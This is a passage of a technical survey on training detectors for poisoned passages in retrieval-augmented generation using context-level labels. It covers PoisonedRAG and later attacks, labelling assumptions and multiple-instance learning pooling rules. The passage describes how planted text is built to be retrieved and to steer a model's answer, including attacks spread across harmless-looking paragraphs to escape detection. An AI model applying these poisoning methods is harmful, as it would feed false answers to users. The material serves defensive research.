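# Detecting Poisoned Passages in Retrieval-Augmented Generation from Context-Level Labels

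## Poisoned retrieval and the labels a detector can learn from

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a large language model answers questions using passages that the system fetches from a collection of documents. This lets the model draw on material that is newer or more specialised than its training data. However, anyone who can add text to the collection can plant a *poisoned passage*, which can change the answer once the system fetches it. A detector is a program that flags poisoned passages, ideally before the model reads them.

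A detector that learns from examples usually needs them to be labeled. Researchers who plant the poison themselves know which passages are bad, but the operator of a live system rarely does. The operator may instead have a *context-level label*, a single yes or no for the whole set of passages fetched for one question (the *context*), with no indication of which passage was at fault. Training on these labels is difficult, partly because of how passages get into the context.

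### One question, start to finish

Suppose someone asks a RAG system when the fictional Veldin Bridge opened. The right answer is 1931, but an attacker wants the system to answer 1947.

The operator builds a knowledge base before users ask any questions. Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Security and Privacy*, describe knowledge bases that mix public sources such as Wikipedia and Reddit with private ones such as hospital records. Operators commonly split long documents into short passages, a design that *Embedding-Based Context-Aware Reranker* (2025) calls dominant in many deployed systems. An encoder turns each passage into a vector, called its *embedding*, which the system stores.

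The *retriever* turns the question into a vector too, compares it with the stored ones and keeps the closest matches, say 50 out of several million. A *reranker*, optional but common in production systems, is a slower and more exact model that reorders those 50 and keeps the best few. If it is a cross-encoder, it reads the question and the passage together, whereas the retriever only compares vectors that the encoder computed separately. The *generator*, a large language model, receives the question with the remaining passages and writes the answer. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) write the chain as three functions: candidates = R(q, D), context = R_rerank(q, candidates) and answer = G(q, context), where q is the question and D the knowledge base. The retriever passes on the top J passages and the reranker the top K. Poisoning experiments usually give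 the generator five passages.

For the bridge question, the five are:

1. A town history that dates the opening to 1931.
2. A fluent, confident paragraph that dates it to 1947. The attacker planted it.
3. An engineering article about the bridge's arches, with no opening date.
4. A travel blog that dates it to 1932, through the blogger's own slip.
5. A page about a different bridge on the same river.

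Passage 2 is poisoned. Passage 4 is also wrong, but nobody wrote it to steer the system, so it counts as misleading rather than poisoned. A detector that only flagged false dates would flag both.

The attacker finishes tampering with the documents before the user asks a question. Arzanipour and colleagues place the tampering at the step where the system embeds and stores its documents. *RevPRAG* (2024) describes one method, putting a little text on a website that the system later retrieves. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) also lists malicious edits to Wikipedia, fake news, and insiders with access to a company's private knowledge base.

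To succeed, a passage planted in the knowledge base must be among the few that the system retrieves for the target question, which Zou and colleagues call the retrieval condition, and must then lead the generator to the attacker's answer, which they call the generation condition. Their comparison attacks on Natural Questions (NQ), a benchmark of real Google searches paired with Wikipedia text, show that neither condition is enough alone. Planted text that only matched the question filled the context, yet the system gave the attacker's answer just 3% of the time. Text optimised only to sway the generator never reached the context, and the system gave the attacker's answer 2% of the time.

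### PoisonedRAG as the standard test

PoisonedRAG, an attack built by Zou and colleagues, uses a separate part of each planted passage to meet each of the two conditions. One part makes the passage resemble the target question, and the other, written by a language model, supports the false answer. Zou and colleagues targeted 100 questions with short factual answers from each of three datasets. For each question, they planted five passages among 2.7 to 8.8 million clean ones and let the system retrieve five. When Google's PaLM 2 was the generator and the attacker had no access to the retriever, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the targeted questions on NQ, 99% on HotpotQA (questions that need several pieces of evidence) and 91% on MS-MARCO (Bing searches).

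The set-up favours the attacker. Five planted passages competed for five places in the context and took 96% of them on NQ, so the generator seldom received more than one clean passage. When Zou and colleagues fixed the number of poisoned passages in the context, the attack's success rate on NQ fell from 100% with five to 84% with three and 48% with one. The Veldin Bridge context has one poisoned passage among five, which puts it at the end of that range where the attack is least likely to succeed. Some attacks failed because the planted text also happened to contain the right answer.

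PoisonedRAG has nonetheless become the standard attack for testing defences. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) surveyed 21 published defence evaluations and found that 8 verifiably use poison with PoisonedRAG's construction, and several others adapt it. *GuardRAG* (2026), a defence tested on generators up to GPT-5, still takes its standard five-passage retrieval from PoisonedRAG.

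Later measurements show lower attack success than the original ones. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested 13 attacks and 7 defences on five standard question sets and ten expanded versions of them. Using the original code, they found that PoisonedRAG succeeded 62% of the time on NQ and between 62% and 91% across the five standard sets. Its passages reached the context as often as before, but the language models had changed. The model that wrote the poison mattered a good deal. When GPT-4.1 wrote it instead of the smaller GPT-4o-mini, success on NQ rose to 84%.

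The expanded sets reduced attack success much more. Five extra correct passages per question cut it to 11% on NQ, and thirty cut it to 3%. These passages were written to match the target questions closely, so an ordinary encyclopaedia would probably protect a system less.

The seven defences were disappointing. Two were simple detectors, one flagging text with high perplexity (text that a language model finds improbable) and the other flagging embeddings of unusual length. With these in place, PoisonedRAG's success rate on NQ was still 60% and 61%, respectively. TrustRAG, which clusters the retrieved passages to remove suspect ones and then has the generator weigh the rest against its own knowledge, lowered the rate to 5% but also reduced accuracy. The protected system answered 68% of the attacked questions correctly, compared with 82% for an undefended system without an attack. According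 to the protected system's logs, the filter often deleted all five passages when all five were clean.

Rerankers help too. In Yang and colleagues' experiments on NQ, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 72.6% to 34.8% with one reranker and 31.6% with another, although neither was trained on poisoned passages. Part of the drop may have come from appending the target question to every candidate before reranking, which cancels an advantage that the planted passages had. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) reports a similar fall for a different attack, from roughly 85–94% with a retriever alone to 14–24% when the pipeline also splits documents and reranks them.

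Even so, poisoning remains an unsolved problem. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, limited the attacker to a single passage per question and still reached 84–98% attack success in a pipeline without a reranker. They had reason to expect that one passage might be enough, because most questions in a sample of 50 from NQ had fewer than three passages in the top five that supported the right answer, leaving little correct text to outweigh. Rerankers also cut this attack sharply, but Yang and colleagues later built an attack that survives reranking. Single-passage attacks are a problem for context-level labels too. A "poisoned" label on the set is right for every passage if all five are poisoned, but if only one is, applying the label to each passage mislabels the other four.

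### What a label can cover, and what it costs

Labels can exist at three levels, and a detector can also do without them.

| Level | Record for the Veldin Bridge question | What someone must do to obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Passage | 2 is poisoned; 1, 3, 4 and 5 are clean | Judge every passage, including where it came from |
| Context | The set of five is poisoned | Establish that poison reached this question |
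| Answer | "1947" is wrong | Know the right answer, or wait for a complaint |
| None | Nothing | Nothing, though someone must still choose a threshold |

Labelling passages is easy in a laboratory, where the researcher planted the poison, but hard in a live system. In *Who Taught the Lie?*, a study of how to trace poison after an attack, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) point out that a handful of poisoned texts may sit among millions of benign ones, and that checking each one's responsibility for a wrong answer would take too many resources. An annotator can manage to read five passages, but telling passage 2 from passage 4 depends on who wrote the text and why, which closer reading does not establish.

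The effort needed to label a context depends on how the operator obtains the label. In one hypothetical case, an operator replays the bridge question against an older copy of the knowledge base after a suspicious bulk upload, and the answer changes from 1947 back to 1931. Further checks confirm an attack. Three of the five passages arrived after the old copy was made, so the operator can mark the context as poisoned without knowing which of the three changed the answer. This takes some investigation, but much less than judging every passage.

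Answer labels are the easiest to collect, since many chat products already have a button for reporting a bad response, but they are a poor guide to poisoning. According to the same tracing study, wrong answers can also come from the model's own limitations or from false beliefs it absorbed in training. In the original PoisonedRAG experiments, the system answered only 70% of the NQ target questions correctly before any attack. Suppose that an attacker targets 10 questions in every 1,000 and always succeeds, and that the system gets 30% of the remaining 990 wrong. Poisoning would then cause 10 wrong answers, and other errors would account for 297. A correct answer also does not prove that the context is clean, since about half of the attacks on NQ failed to produce the attacker's answer when one passage in five was poisoned.

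In machine learning, *weak supervision* means training on labels that are coarser, noisier or scarcer than the predictions wanted from the model. An accurate context label is weak because it is coarse. It describes the five passages together without identifying which of them is poisoned. An answer label is both coarse and noisy. The usual method for coarse labels on sets is multiple-instance learning, which normally assumes that a set is positive if and only if at least one member is. CEG-RAG (2026) is the only published system found so far that applies this method to poisoned contexts.

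### How to score a detector

In a hypothetical test, 100 of 1,000 contexts contain poison. The detector scores each context, and the operator flags those above a threshold. Five measures recur in this literature.

- *True-positive rate*: the share of poisoned contexts that the detector flags. If it flags 80 of the 100, the rate is 0.80.
- *Miss rate*, or false-negative rate: the share of poisoned contexts that it lets through. Here that is 20 of 100, or 0.20.
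- *False-positive rate*: the share of clean contexts that it flags. If it flags 45 of the 900, the rate is 0.05.
- *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve: the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned context scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. If 85,500 of the 90,000 possible pairs come out in the right order, AUROC is 0.95. Guessing gives 0.5.
- *Attack success rate* (ASR): the share of targeted questions on which the system gives the attacker's chosen answer. If that happens on 62 of 100 targeted questions, ASR is 0.62.

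ASR measures the whole system, so it is a poor substitute for the detection rates. In the 2025 benchmark, it fell from 62% to 3% without a detector because the knowledge base held more correct text. TrustRAG had a low ASR, but its filter discarded good passages.

AUROC summarises how well a detector's scores rank contexts over all possible thresholds, but a deployed detector uses only one, its *operating point*. A detector with a high AUROC can still perform badly at that threshold. Kumar and Sahaym report a scorer of their own with an AUROC of 0.953 that missed 98.6% of poisoned passages at the threshold it used. A miss rate also means little without the false-positive rate, since a detector can reach a miss rate of zero by flagging everything. Of the 21 evaluations in Kumar and Sahaym's survey, 12 give no false-positive rate at the operating point.

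Passage-level and context-level rates are not directly comparable. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of clean passages will, if its errors are independent, flag at least one passage in about 23% of clean five-passage contexts (1 − 0.95⁵).

Finally, the share of poisoned contexts is likely to be far higher in test sets than in live traffic. Zou and colleagues found that PoisonedRAG's passages were retrieved for only 0.3% of the questions they did not target, so an attack on a few questions leaves nearly all other contexts clean. If one context in 1,000 is poisoned, the detector from the example, with a true-positive rate of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, would raise 80 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones over 100,000 questions.

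## What a "poisoned context" label asserts

An operator who marks the Veldin Bridge context as poisoned may mean that a planted passage was among its five passages, whatever the system answered (a *presence label*), or that a planted passage changed the answer (an *effect label*). Both labels apply when the system answers 1947 because of passage 2, which was planted. The labels disagree often enough in other cases that a detector trained on one and tested on the other can look much better or worse than it is.

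### Presence and effect

Let C be the context, P the planted passages in it, and G(q, C) the system's answer to question q. The presence label is 1 if P contains at least one passage. The effect label is 1 if G(q, C) is the attacker's answer and G(q, C without P) is not. Establishing the effect properly requires knowing P and running the system at least twice, with and without P. Five outcomes for the bridge question show where the labels differ.

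| Context | System's answer | Presence label | Effect label | Wrong answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Includes passage 2 | 1947, but 1931 without passage 2 | Poisoned | Poisoned | Yes |
| Includes passage 2 | 1931 | Poisoned | Clean | No |
| Includes passage 2 | 1932, from the travel blog | Poisoned | Clean | Yes |
| Includes passage 2 | 1947, and still 1947 without passage 2 | Poisoned | Clean | Yes |
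| Lacks passage 2 | 1932, from the travel blog | Clean | Clean | Yes |

If the system answers 1931, the poison did not work, and if it answers 1932, it has made an ordinary mistake, whether or not there was an attacker. The hardest outcome to label is when the model had already learned 1947, the attacker's answer, in training. The context then contains the poison and the model gives the attacker's answer, but the poison did not cause it.

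These outcomes are not rare. Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, took 100 questions about common misconceptions and kept those that a model answered correctly without any passages. GPT-4o answered 74 correctly. The model then answered each of the kept questions again, this time with three passages. When all three came from Wikipedia, GPT-4o got 28 of the 74 wrong. It got 31 wrong when one of the three was fabricated, 34 when two were, and 42 when all three were. It still answered 32 questions correctly when every passage contradicted the right answer. The smaller Llama 3.1's error rate rose from 42% with clean passages to 56% with only fabricated ones.

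GPT-4o answered questions using 74 clean contexts and 74 fully poisoned ones. Labelling a context as poisoned whenever the answer was wrong would flag 70 contexts, 28 of them clean, and miss 32 poisoned ones. The error rate on clean contexts is surprisingly high, and Yigit-Sert suggests that the automatic Wikipedia search sometimes returned noisy or incomplete evidence. Better retrieval would probably make wrong answers a more reliable sign of poisoning, but this method would still miss poisoned contexts that GPT-4o answered correctly.

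Some detectors leave out the ambiguous outcomes. In *RevPRAG*, an example counts as poisoned only if the system retrieved poison and gave the attacker's answer, and as correct only if it retrieved accurate text and answered correctly. Cases where the system resisted the poison or made an ordinary mistake belong to neither class, so the detection rates describe only successful attacks. *Defending RAG Against Knowledge Poisoning Using Cross-Encoder Activation Signals* (Moradi, Noughabi and colleagues, 2026) presents CEG-RAG, which mixes the two meanings. According to the notes in its code repository, CyberScienceLab's *CEG-RAG*, its context labels mark the presence of poison, but its poisoned training files come from successful attacks.

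Presence is the better target for a detector that acts before the generator runs. Effect labels depend on the generator, so replacing it changes some of the labels even if the contexts stay the same. In Yigit-Sert's experiment, GPT-4o answered wrongly 46% of the time and Llama 3.1 58% of the time when given the same mixture of two fabricated passages and one clean one. Effect labels are still useful for deciding which incidents to deal with first.

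### Where labels come from

Researchers who stage their own attack know which passages they planted, but not necessarily which contexts those passages reached. If they label every targeted question as poisoned, they will mislabel the contexts from which the retriever or reranker dropped the planted text. This matters more in pipelines with a reranker, since Yang and colleagues found that reranking greatly weakens earlier attacks. Researchers can avoid the error by checking the final context for planted passages before labelling it. Clean labels are harder to check because they assume that the original collection contained no poison, and nobody has read its millions of web pages to confirm this.

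The main advantage of incident reports is that they come from real use. In *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) built RAGForensics, a tracing system that starts from a question and a user-reported wrong answer. It retrieves the top five passages and has a language model judge each one, then removes flagged passages and retrieves again until it has five that the judge accepts. Zhang and colleagues call reports with no attack behind them "non-poisoned feedback". To identify these, RAGForensics asks the question again after the removals. If the same wrong answer comes back, the operator concludes that an attack did not cause it.

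In the bridge example, this check would remove passage 2, and the answer would return to 1931. But if the system had answered 1932 and a user had complained, the judge would probably flag the travel blog, removing the blog would change the answer, and the operator would record an attack that never happened. The check tests whether a passage influenced the answer, and cannot establish who wrote the passage or why. It can also miss a planted passage if the model would answer 1947 even without passage 2, in which case the operator would record the passage as non-poisoned feedback.

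Reports are also incomplete. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that RAGForensics cannot trace untargeted attacks, which aim at any wrong answer instead of a chosen one, because the reported answer then gives too little information to link it to particular passages. Users do not complain about poison that failed to change the model's answer, and they often miss a plausible wrong date. An operator who labels every context without a complaint as clean will therefore mislabel some poisoned ones.

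A judging model can label passages before any user complains or, as in RAGForensics, after a complaint. The RAGForensics judge reads one passage at a time, alongside the question and the reported answer, and decides whether the passage pushes a reader towards that answer. The prompt includes an instruction to ignore whether the answer is true. Zhang and colleagues report that, across three attacks and three question sets, GPT-4o-mini as the judge wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of clean passages and missed at most 3.2% of poisoned ones. Other judging models wrongly flagged up to 5.0% of clean passages on NQ for one attack. A cruder method, which matches keywords from the passage against the reported answer, wrongly flagged 34% of clean passages on NQ under PoisonedRAG.

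Those error rates are impressive, but the main experiments used only reports from attacks that had succeeded. They did not test the judge on complaints about ordinary mistakes, which would make up much of a real feedback queue. Passage-level errors also add up in context labels. If they are independent, a 2.7% error rate per passage means that about 13% of clean five-passage contexts are mislabeled.

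### The standard assumption

Multiple-instance learning needs a rule that connects the label on a set with the unseen labels of its members. Let y be the context label, and let y_i be 1 if passage i is poisoned and 0 if it is not. The standard MIL assumption is

y = max(y_1, y_2, …, y_n).

For the Veldin Bridge context, y = max(0, 1, 0, 0, 0) = 1. Foulds and Frank (2010), in *A review of multi-instance learning assumptions*, write the same rule as a logical "or", g(x_1) ∨ g(x_2) ∨ … ∨ g(x_n), where g is the unknown process that labels each instance x_i. In their example, a bunch of keys is useful if at least one of its keys opens a locked door. The learner finds out which bunches are useful but never which keys open it.

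A second premise, implicit in the notation g(x_i), is that a passage's label depends only on that passage, and not on its neighbours, the question or the generator. Several of the hard cases below satisfy the maximum but violate this premise.

The rule is also asymmetric. Labeling a five-passage context clean labels all five passages clean. Labeling it poisoned excludes only the case in which all five are clean, which leaves 2⁵ − 1 = 31 possible combinations of poisoned and clean passages. Foulds and Frank point out that swapping the two labels changes the rule, because a context would then count as clean if at least one of its passages were clean.

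Because of this asymmetry, errors in the clean labels are especially harmful. Suppose passage 2 is poisoned but fails to mislead the model, so an effect label marks the context as clean. The standard rule then treats passage 2 as certainly clean. If the same passage later misleads the model in a context with less correct text, that context is labeled "poisoned", and the learner has contradictory information about the same passage. A "poisoned" label on a clean context causes a different problem, because none of the five passages is poisoned and the learner can satisfy the label by treating any one of them as suspicious.

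Foulds and Frank review several alternatives. Their threshold-based assumption requires a minimum number of positive members. It allows several kinds of member, each with its own minimum, but with "poisoned" as the only kind it reduces to

y = 1 if y_1 + y_2 + … + y_n ≥ t, and 0 otherwise.

Setting t = 1 gives the standard rule. With t = 3, the Veldin Bridge context would be labeled clean, since it has only one poisoned passage.

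Under the collective assumption, every member contributes equally, and the probability that the context is positive is the average of the probabilities for its passages:

Pr(y = 1 | C) = (1/n) × [Pr(y = 1 | x_1) + … + Pr(y = 1 | x_n)].

If the passage labels are certain, this gives the Veldin Bridge context a probability of 0.2. A weighted version lets some passages count for more. If passage 2 has a weight of 100 and each of the others has a weight of 1, the probability becomes 100/104, or about 0.96. Foulds and Frank note that suitable weights can bring this version very close to the standard rule. All of these rules are assumptions about how labels arise. A detector combines its own passage scores with an aggregation rule, which is a separate choice but should fit the assumption about labels.

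### One poisoned passage among many

With presence labels, the standard assumption still holds when only one of 50 passages is poisoned, because the maximum of forty-nine zeros and a one is still one. The *witness rate*, the share of passages in a poisoned context that are themselves poisoned, falls from 0.2 in the bridge example to 0.02. The lower rate makes learning harder but does not make the assumption false. The collective assumption would be a poor replacement here, since an average of 0.02 is hard to tell from a clean context's average of zero.

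Effect labels violate the rule because one poisoned passage often fails where several succeed, as in the original PoisonedRAG experiments. A fixed threshold on the number of poisoned passages is an incomplete fix because it ignores how much correct text they have to outweigh.

Evidence from a related task suggests that the effect of a false statement depends heavily on what else is in the context. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) covers AI agents that answer from a shared store of remembered statements rather than from retrieved passages. When a false statement was the only one on its subject, the agents repeated it 97–99% of the time. When a true statement was also present, they gave only the false answer in 15% of 160 trials and gave both answers in another 46 trials. With three or more false statements and a single true one, the share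 giving only the false answer rose to 42%. The trials with a competing true statement all came from one type of scenario, so the exact percentages may not carry over to retrieval.

A rule with signed weights fits this pattern better than a count. Under what Foulds and Frank call the weighted linear threshold assumption, each member of a set adds to or subtracts from a total, and the set is positive if the total plus a constant is at least zero. For example, each passage that supports the attacker's answer could have a weight of +1, each that supports the right answer −1, and the rest almost 0, with a constant of −0.5. One unopposed false passage then gives a positive score of 0.5. One false and one true passage give a negative score of −0.5, and three false passages against one true one give 1.5. For the Veldin Bridge, passage 1 cancels passage 2, so the rule predicts that the model will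 answer correctly. The rule is crude, since 42% is not a reliable success, but it includes the opposing evidence that both the standard rule and a plain threshold leave out.

### A claim spread over harmless-looking passages

The standard assumption fits less well when no single passage contains the attack. Pereira, Maia and Praça (2026) designed such an attack in *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning*. For each question, a language model writes five short paragraphs in a neutral reference style, none of which mentions the right answer. By default, only about 24 of a paragraph's 120 words support the false claim. One paragraph selects details that make the claim plausible, another connects the question with related ideas, a third blurs the difference between the right and wrong answers, a fourth takes the claim for granted as background, and a fifth states it briefly.

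For the Veldin Bridge, one passage might describe steel shortages that delayed construction in the region, and another might call the late 1940s a busy time for new river crossings. A third might mention in passing the crowds of "the bridge's first summer" after the war. An editor who saw any one of these passages alone would have little reason to remove it.

Pereira and colleagues tested the attack in 108 configurations. It generally succeeded more often when the system retrieved more passages and when the attacker had poisoned more of its databases, while adding a clean database helped protect the system. Poison in the context did not always change the answer, because the generator sometimes declined to answer or relied on the clean evidence. They also scored how visible the poison was in each document. Most of the text was rated normal, far more than under a direct attack. However, the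 scoring uses a hand-made checklist that gives the most points for stating the false answer outright, which the attack mostly avoids. The result is therefore good evidence that the attack leaves little visible trace in the text, but it does not show that a trained detector would miss it.

With presence labels, the context's label is still the maximum of its passages' labels, because the attacker planted all five passages and any one of them makes the context poisoned. But a passage's label no longer depends on the passage alone, since an honest historian could have written the paragraph about steel shortages word for word. The separate passages may therefore give a learner nothing to learn from, even when the context is correctly labeled as poisoned. The label is also coarse within passages, because about four-fifths of each planted paragraph is ordinary text. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026), a study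 of tracing poison within passages, notes that only a minority of existing tracing and removal methods work below the passage level.

With effect labels, the maximum also fails, because the attack relies on several weak passages together. A threshold partly fixes this when each planted passage leans detectably towards 1947, since the rule can require three leaning passages before it counts the context as poisoned. However, honest passages also lean in various directions, and it is suspicious when several lean towards the same wrong answer. Foulds and Frank describe a graph-based assumption in which the label depends on relations between members, such as which ones lie close together. That seems to fit this attack better than a count does, although Pereira and colleagues did not test such a detector.

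### Honest text that misleads

Passage 4, the travel blog with the wrong date, raises a question about what y_i means. So would an old page announcing a planned opening in 1932, which was honest when written but is now wrong. In *Worse than Zero-shot?*, Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025) collected many real passages with a similar effect in RAGuard, a fact-checking dataset that pairs 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates with 16,331 Reddit documents. The misleading documents rely on slant, omission or framing and rarely contain an outright falsehood.

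Zeng and colleagues labelled each document by its effect on GPT-4's answer. They gave GPT-4 a claim with one document as its only context and compared its verdict with that of professional fact-checkers. The document counted as misleading if GPT-4 got the claim wrong. By this test, 1,812 documents, or 11%, were misleading. When a retrieval system fetched five documents per claim, at least one was misleading for 44.8% of claims. An operator who equated "misleading" with "poisoned" would label almost half of these contexts as attacks, even though Zeng and colleagues had planted no documents.

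The labels also depend partly on who reads the text. On a subset of the documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with GPT-4's labels at a Cohen's kappa of 0.789 and Gemini 1.5 Flash at 0.650, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. People handled the documents much better than the models did. In a small study with four annotators and 64 examples, the two who knew little about politics became more accurate when they saw the documents, and the two experts remained accurate.

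Text that produces a wrong answer is not necessarily poisoned. None of Foulds and Frank's alternatives fixes this problem, because they change how passage labels combine without changing what a passage label means. The operator has to choose that meaning. The label can cover all harmful text, which makes the travel blog a legitimate positive and the detector a misinformation filter. Or it can cover only planted text, in which case the detector needs information about origin, such as the author, source and upload date.

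### Harmful for one question, harmless for another

In one of Zeng and colleagues' examples, a retrieved post misled a model only because of its date. The claim was about 2010, and the post was about the beginning of the COVID pandemic. People could see that the periods did not match, but the model treated the post as contradicting the claim. The same post might have been useful evidence if the claim had been about 2020.

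Planted text can behave in the same way. If a user asks which river the Veldin Bridge crosses, passage 2 may well name the right river, and its false date does no harm. The standard rule, as Foulds and Frank write it, cannot represent this because g gives each passage a single label for all questions. Defining each instance as a question paired with a passage, so that y_i = g(q, x_i), fixes this without changing the maximum. A cross-encoder reranker already processes the question and passage together, so its internal features are a natural input for a detector built on this version of the assumption.

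The labels have to change along with the instance. An operator who labels by origin will mark the river context as poisoned because it contains a planted passage, even though nothing about the river question and passage 2 together suggests an attack. That label is right for cleaning the knowledge base, but it adds a misleading training example if the goal is to protect answers. Such examples should be rare with narrowly targeted poison, since PoisonedRAG's passages are seldom retrieved for other questions, but a tampered encyclopaedia article on a popular subject could produce many.

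## Combining passage scores into a context score

A context-level label covers the whole Veldin Bridge context, but a detector has to examine its five passages separately, so training must connect the label to the passages. The crudest method gives every passage the label of its context.

### Copying the label to every passage

Label copying marks all five Veldin Bridge passages "poisoned", and an ordinary classifier trains on them as if someone had checked each one. Passages from clean contexts inherit the label "clean", which is correct under the standard MIL assumption, so only the "poisoned" labels can be wrong. At a witness rate of 1/5, four of the five "poisoned" labels are wrong, a noise rate of 80%, while at 5/5 all of them are correct.

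A detector can still rank poisoned passages above clean ones when the noise rate is 80%. Suppose that poisoned and clean contexts are equally common in training and that the detector's features separate poisoned passages perfectly. Each pair of one poisoned and one clean context contains nine clean passages, four with the wrong label and five with the right one. The best prediction is then 4/9, or 0.44, for a clean passage and 1 for a poisoned passage, so the poisoned passage ranks first. *Weakly Supervised AUC Optimization* (2023) shows more generally that learning to rank the members of positive sets above the members of negative sets is consistent with learning to rank truly positive members above negative ones.

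The passage scores are less reliable than their ranking. With three poisoned contexts for every clean one, 12 of every 17 clean passages have the wrong label, and the best prediction for a clean passage rises to 0.71. A detector that flags anything above 0.5 would then flag every passage.

This reasoning also assumes that clean passages look the same in poisoned and clean contexts. *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class* (2011) traces the link between MIL and one-sided label noise to early work that treated all instances as statistically independent. Retrieved passages are not independent, because the retriever chose them all for the same question. If every bridge question in the training data were attacked, the town history and the engineering article would appear only with "poisoned" labels, and the classifier could learn to flag passages about bridges.

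Label copying nonetheless does well in practice. *Multiple Instance Learning* (2016), a survey of the field, compares methods on 58 problems built from photographs, bird recordings and newsgroup posts. Label copying was one of the two best methods for classifying individual members, even though on average only 3.7% of the posts in a positive newsgroup set were positive. In further tests that varied the witness rate, copying matched the best MIL methods once the rate passed 50%.

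None of that data involved retrieved passages, but it makes label copying the baseline a poisoning detector should beat, especially in tests modelled on PoisonedRAG, where planted passages can fill the whole context and nearly all the copied labels are correct. CyberScienceLab also plants five passages for each targeted question in its tests of CEG-RAG.

### Relabelling and the single witness

A classifier trained on copied labels can help correct those labels, because it already ranks the passages. *Support Vector Machines for Multiple-Instance Learning*, by Andrews, Tsochantaridis and Hofmann, presents two methods based on this idea. Both use a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two classes.

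The mi-SVM method starts by giving each passage its context's label and fitting an SVM. It then rescores every passage in the poisoned contexts and relabels each one by which side of the SVM's boundary it falls on. If this would leave a poisoned context with no poisoned passage, its highest-scoring passage keeps the poisoned label. The method refits the SVM and repeats these steps until the labels stop changing. In the bridge context, the first round might relabel the engineering article and the page about the other bridge as clean, and the next might do the same for the town history.

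MI-SVM, a different method from mi-SVM, represents each poisoned context by one passage, its *witness*. It starts by representing each poisoned context by the average of its passages' features. It then fits an SVM, picks the highest-scoring passage in each poisoned context as the witness, and repeats these two steps until the witnesses stop changing. The other four passages in a poisoned context then have no effect on the boundary. Every passage in a clean context still affects the boundary, since the clean label applies to all of them.

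MI-SVM suits a context with one poisoned passage but wastes information when there are five. Consistent with this, the survey found that MI-SVM had the highest AUROC for classifying members when each positive set contained a single positive member, while mi-SVM and label copying were jointly best across the 58 problems. Andrews and colleagues found no clear difference between the two SVM methods on text. They split medical articles into overlapping windows of at most 50 words, which is about as close as this older work comes to retrieved passages. Both methods can also settle on a poor set of labels, because each round starts from the previous round's mistakes.

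### Pooling scores or pooling features

Neural detectors usually replace these alternating steps with a single formula, so that training can adjust the whole detector at once. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, distinguish two ways to build one. A detector can score each passage and then pool the scores:

s_i = f(x_i), then S = pool(s_1, …, s_n).

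Or it can turn each passage into a vector of features, pool the vectors into one and score that vector once:

h_i = f(x_i), then z = pool(h_1, …, h_n), then S = g(z).

Here x_i is passage i (together with the question, if the detector uses it), s_i is its score between 0 and 1, and S is the context score. Only score pooling gives each passage a score directly. With feature pooling, the detector merges the passages before it produces a score, so an operator needs further calculation to identify which passage to remove.

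Feature pooling has the advantage of combining clues from different passages. Fujikawa and Sato's detector for false statements by language models (*Max-pooling Network Revisited*, 2026) takes the maximum of each feature separately. In retrieval, one feature might respond to an unsupported date and another to a missing source. The pooled vector could then have high values for both even if no single passage did. This might help detect a claim spread over several harmless-looking passages, but it could also cause a false alarm by combining features from several honest ones. *Synthetic Data Reveals Generalization Gaps in Correlated Multiple Instance Learning* (2025) describes a more elaborate design that compares every pair of items in a set before pooling, so it can represent agreement between passages.

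Ilse and colleagues' experiments on tissue images favour feature pooling for classifying whole sets. Averaging features instead of scores raised AUROC from 0.866 to 0.940 on 100 colon images and from 0.719 to 0.796 on 58 breast images. The gains were smaller when pooling with the maximum, from 0.914 to 0.918 on the colon images and from 0.612 to 0.650 on the breast images. However, the 2016 survey cites earlier work that recommends instance-level methods when there are few training sets, so the advantage may depend on the data. Feature pooling is adequate if the system will refuse to answer from a flagged context, but a system that deletes the poison and answers from the remaining passages needs passage scores.

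### Maximum, top-k mean and mean

Suppose a partly trained detector gives passage 2 a score of 0.9 and the other four passages 0.1 each. The context label is "poisoned", so training reduces the loss −log S, where S is the context score. (For a clean context, the loss is −log(1 − S).) The table gives S under four combining rules and the *push* on each passage, which is how fast the loss falls as that passage's score rises.

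| Rule | Context score | Push on passage 2 | Push on the clean passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.90 | 1.11 | None |
| Top-2 mean | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 on one, none on the other three |
| Mean | 0.26 | 0.77 | 0.77 on each |
| Noisy-OR | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.08 on each |

The maximum, S = max(s_1, …, s_n), is the standard MIL assumption applied to scores, and it is the neural counterpart of MI-SVM's witness. Only the highest-scoring passage receives a gradient. This is ideal in the table, where that passage is the poisoned one. But early in training the scores are close to random, and if the travel blog scores highest, training raises its score instead of passage 2's. Training on other contexts then has to correct the mistake. The maximum is also inefficient with clean contexts, because it lowers one score at a time although the label means all five passages are clean.

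With little data, a detector that takes the maximum passage score may therefore fail to learn. *Dual-stream Maximum Self-attention Multi-instance Learning* (2020) includes results for sets of about 100 handwritten digits, in which a set is positive if it contains a nine. Taking the maximum score gave 0.543 with 50 training sets, barely better than guessing, then 0.804 with 100 and 1.000 with 300. Taking the mean gave 0.842, 0.855 and 0.859, so it hardly improved with more data. *A Unified Approach to Count-Based Weakly-Supervised Learning* (2023) also reports that the maximum does badly with fewer than 150 training sets. A context of five passages has fewer wrong candidates than a set of 100 digits, so a poisoning detector may need fewer training contexts than these figures suggest.

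The top-k mean spreads the push over several passages. It averages the k highest scores:

S = (1/k) × (sum of the k highest s_i).

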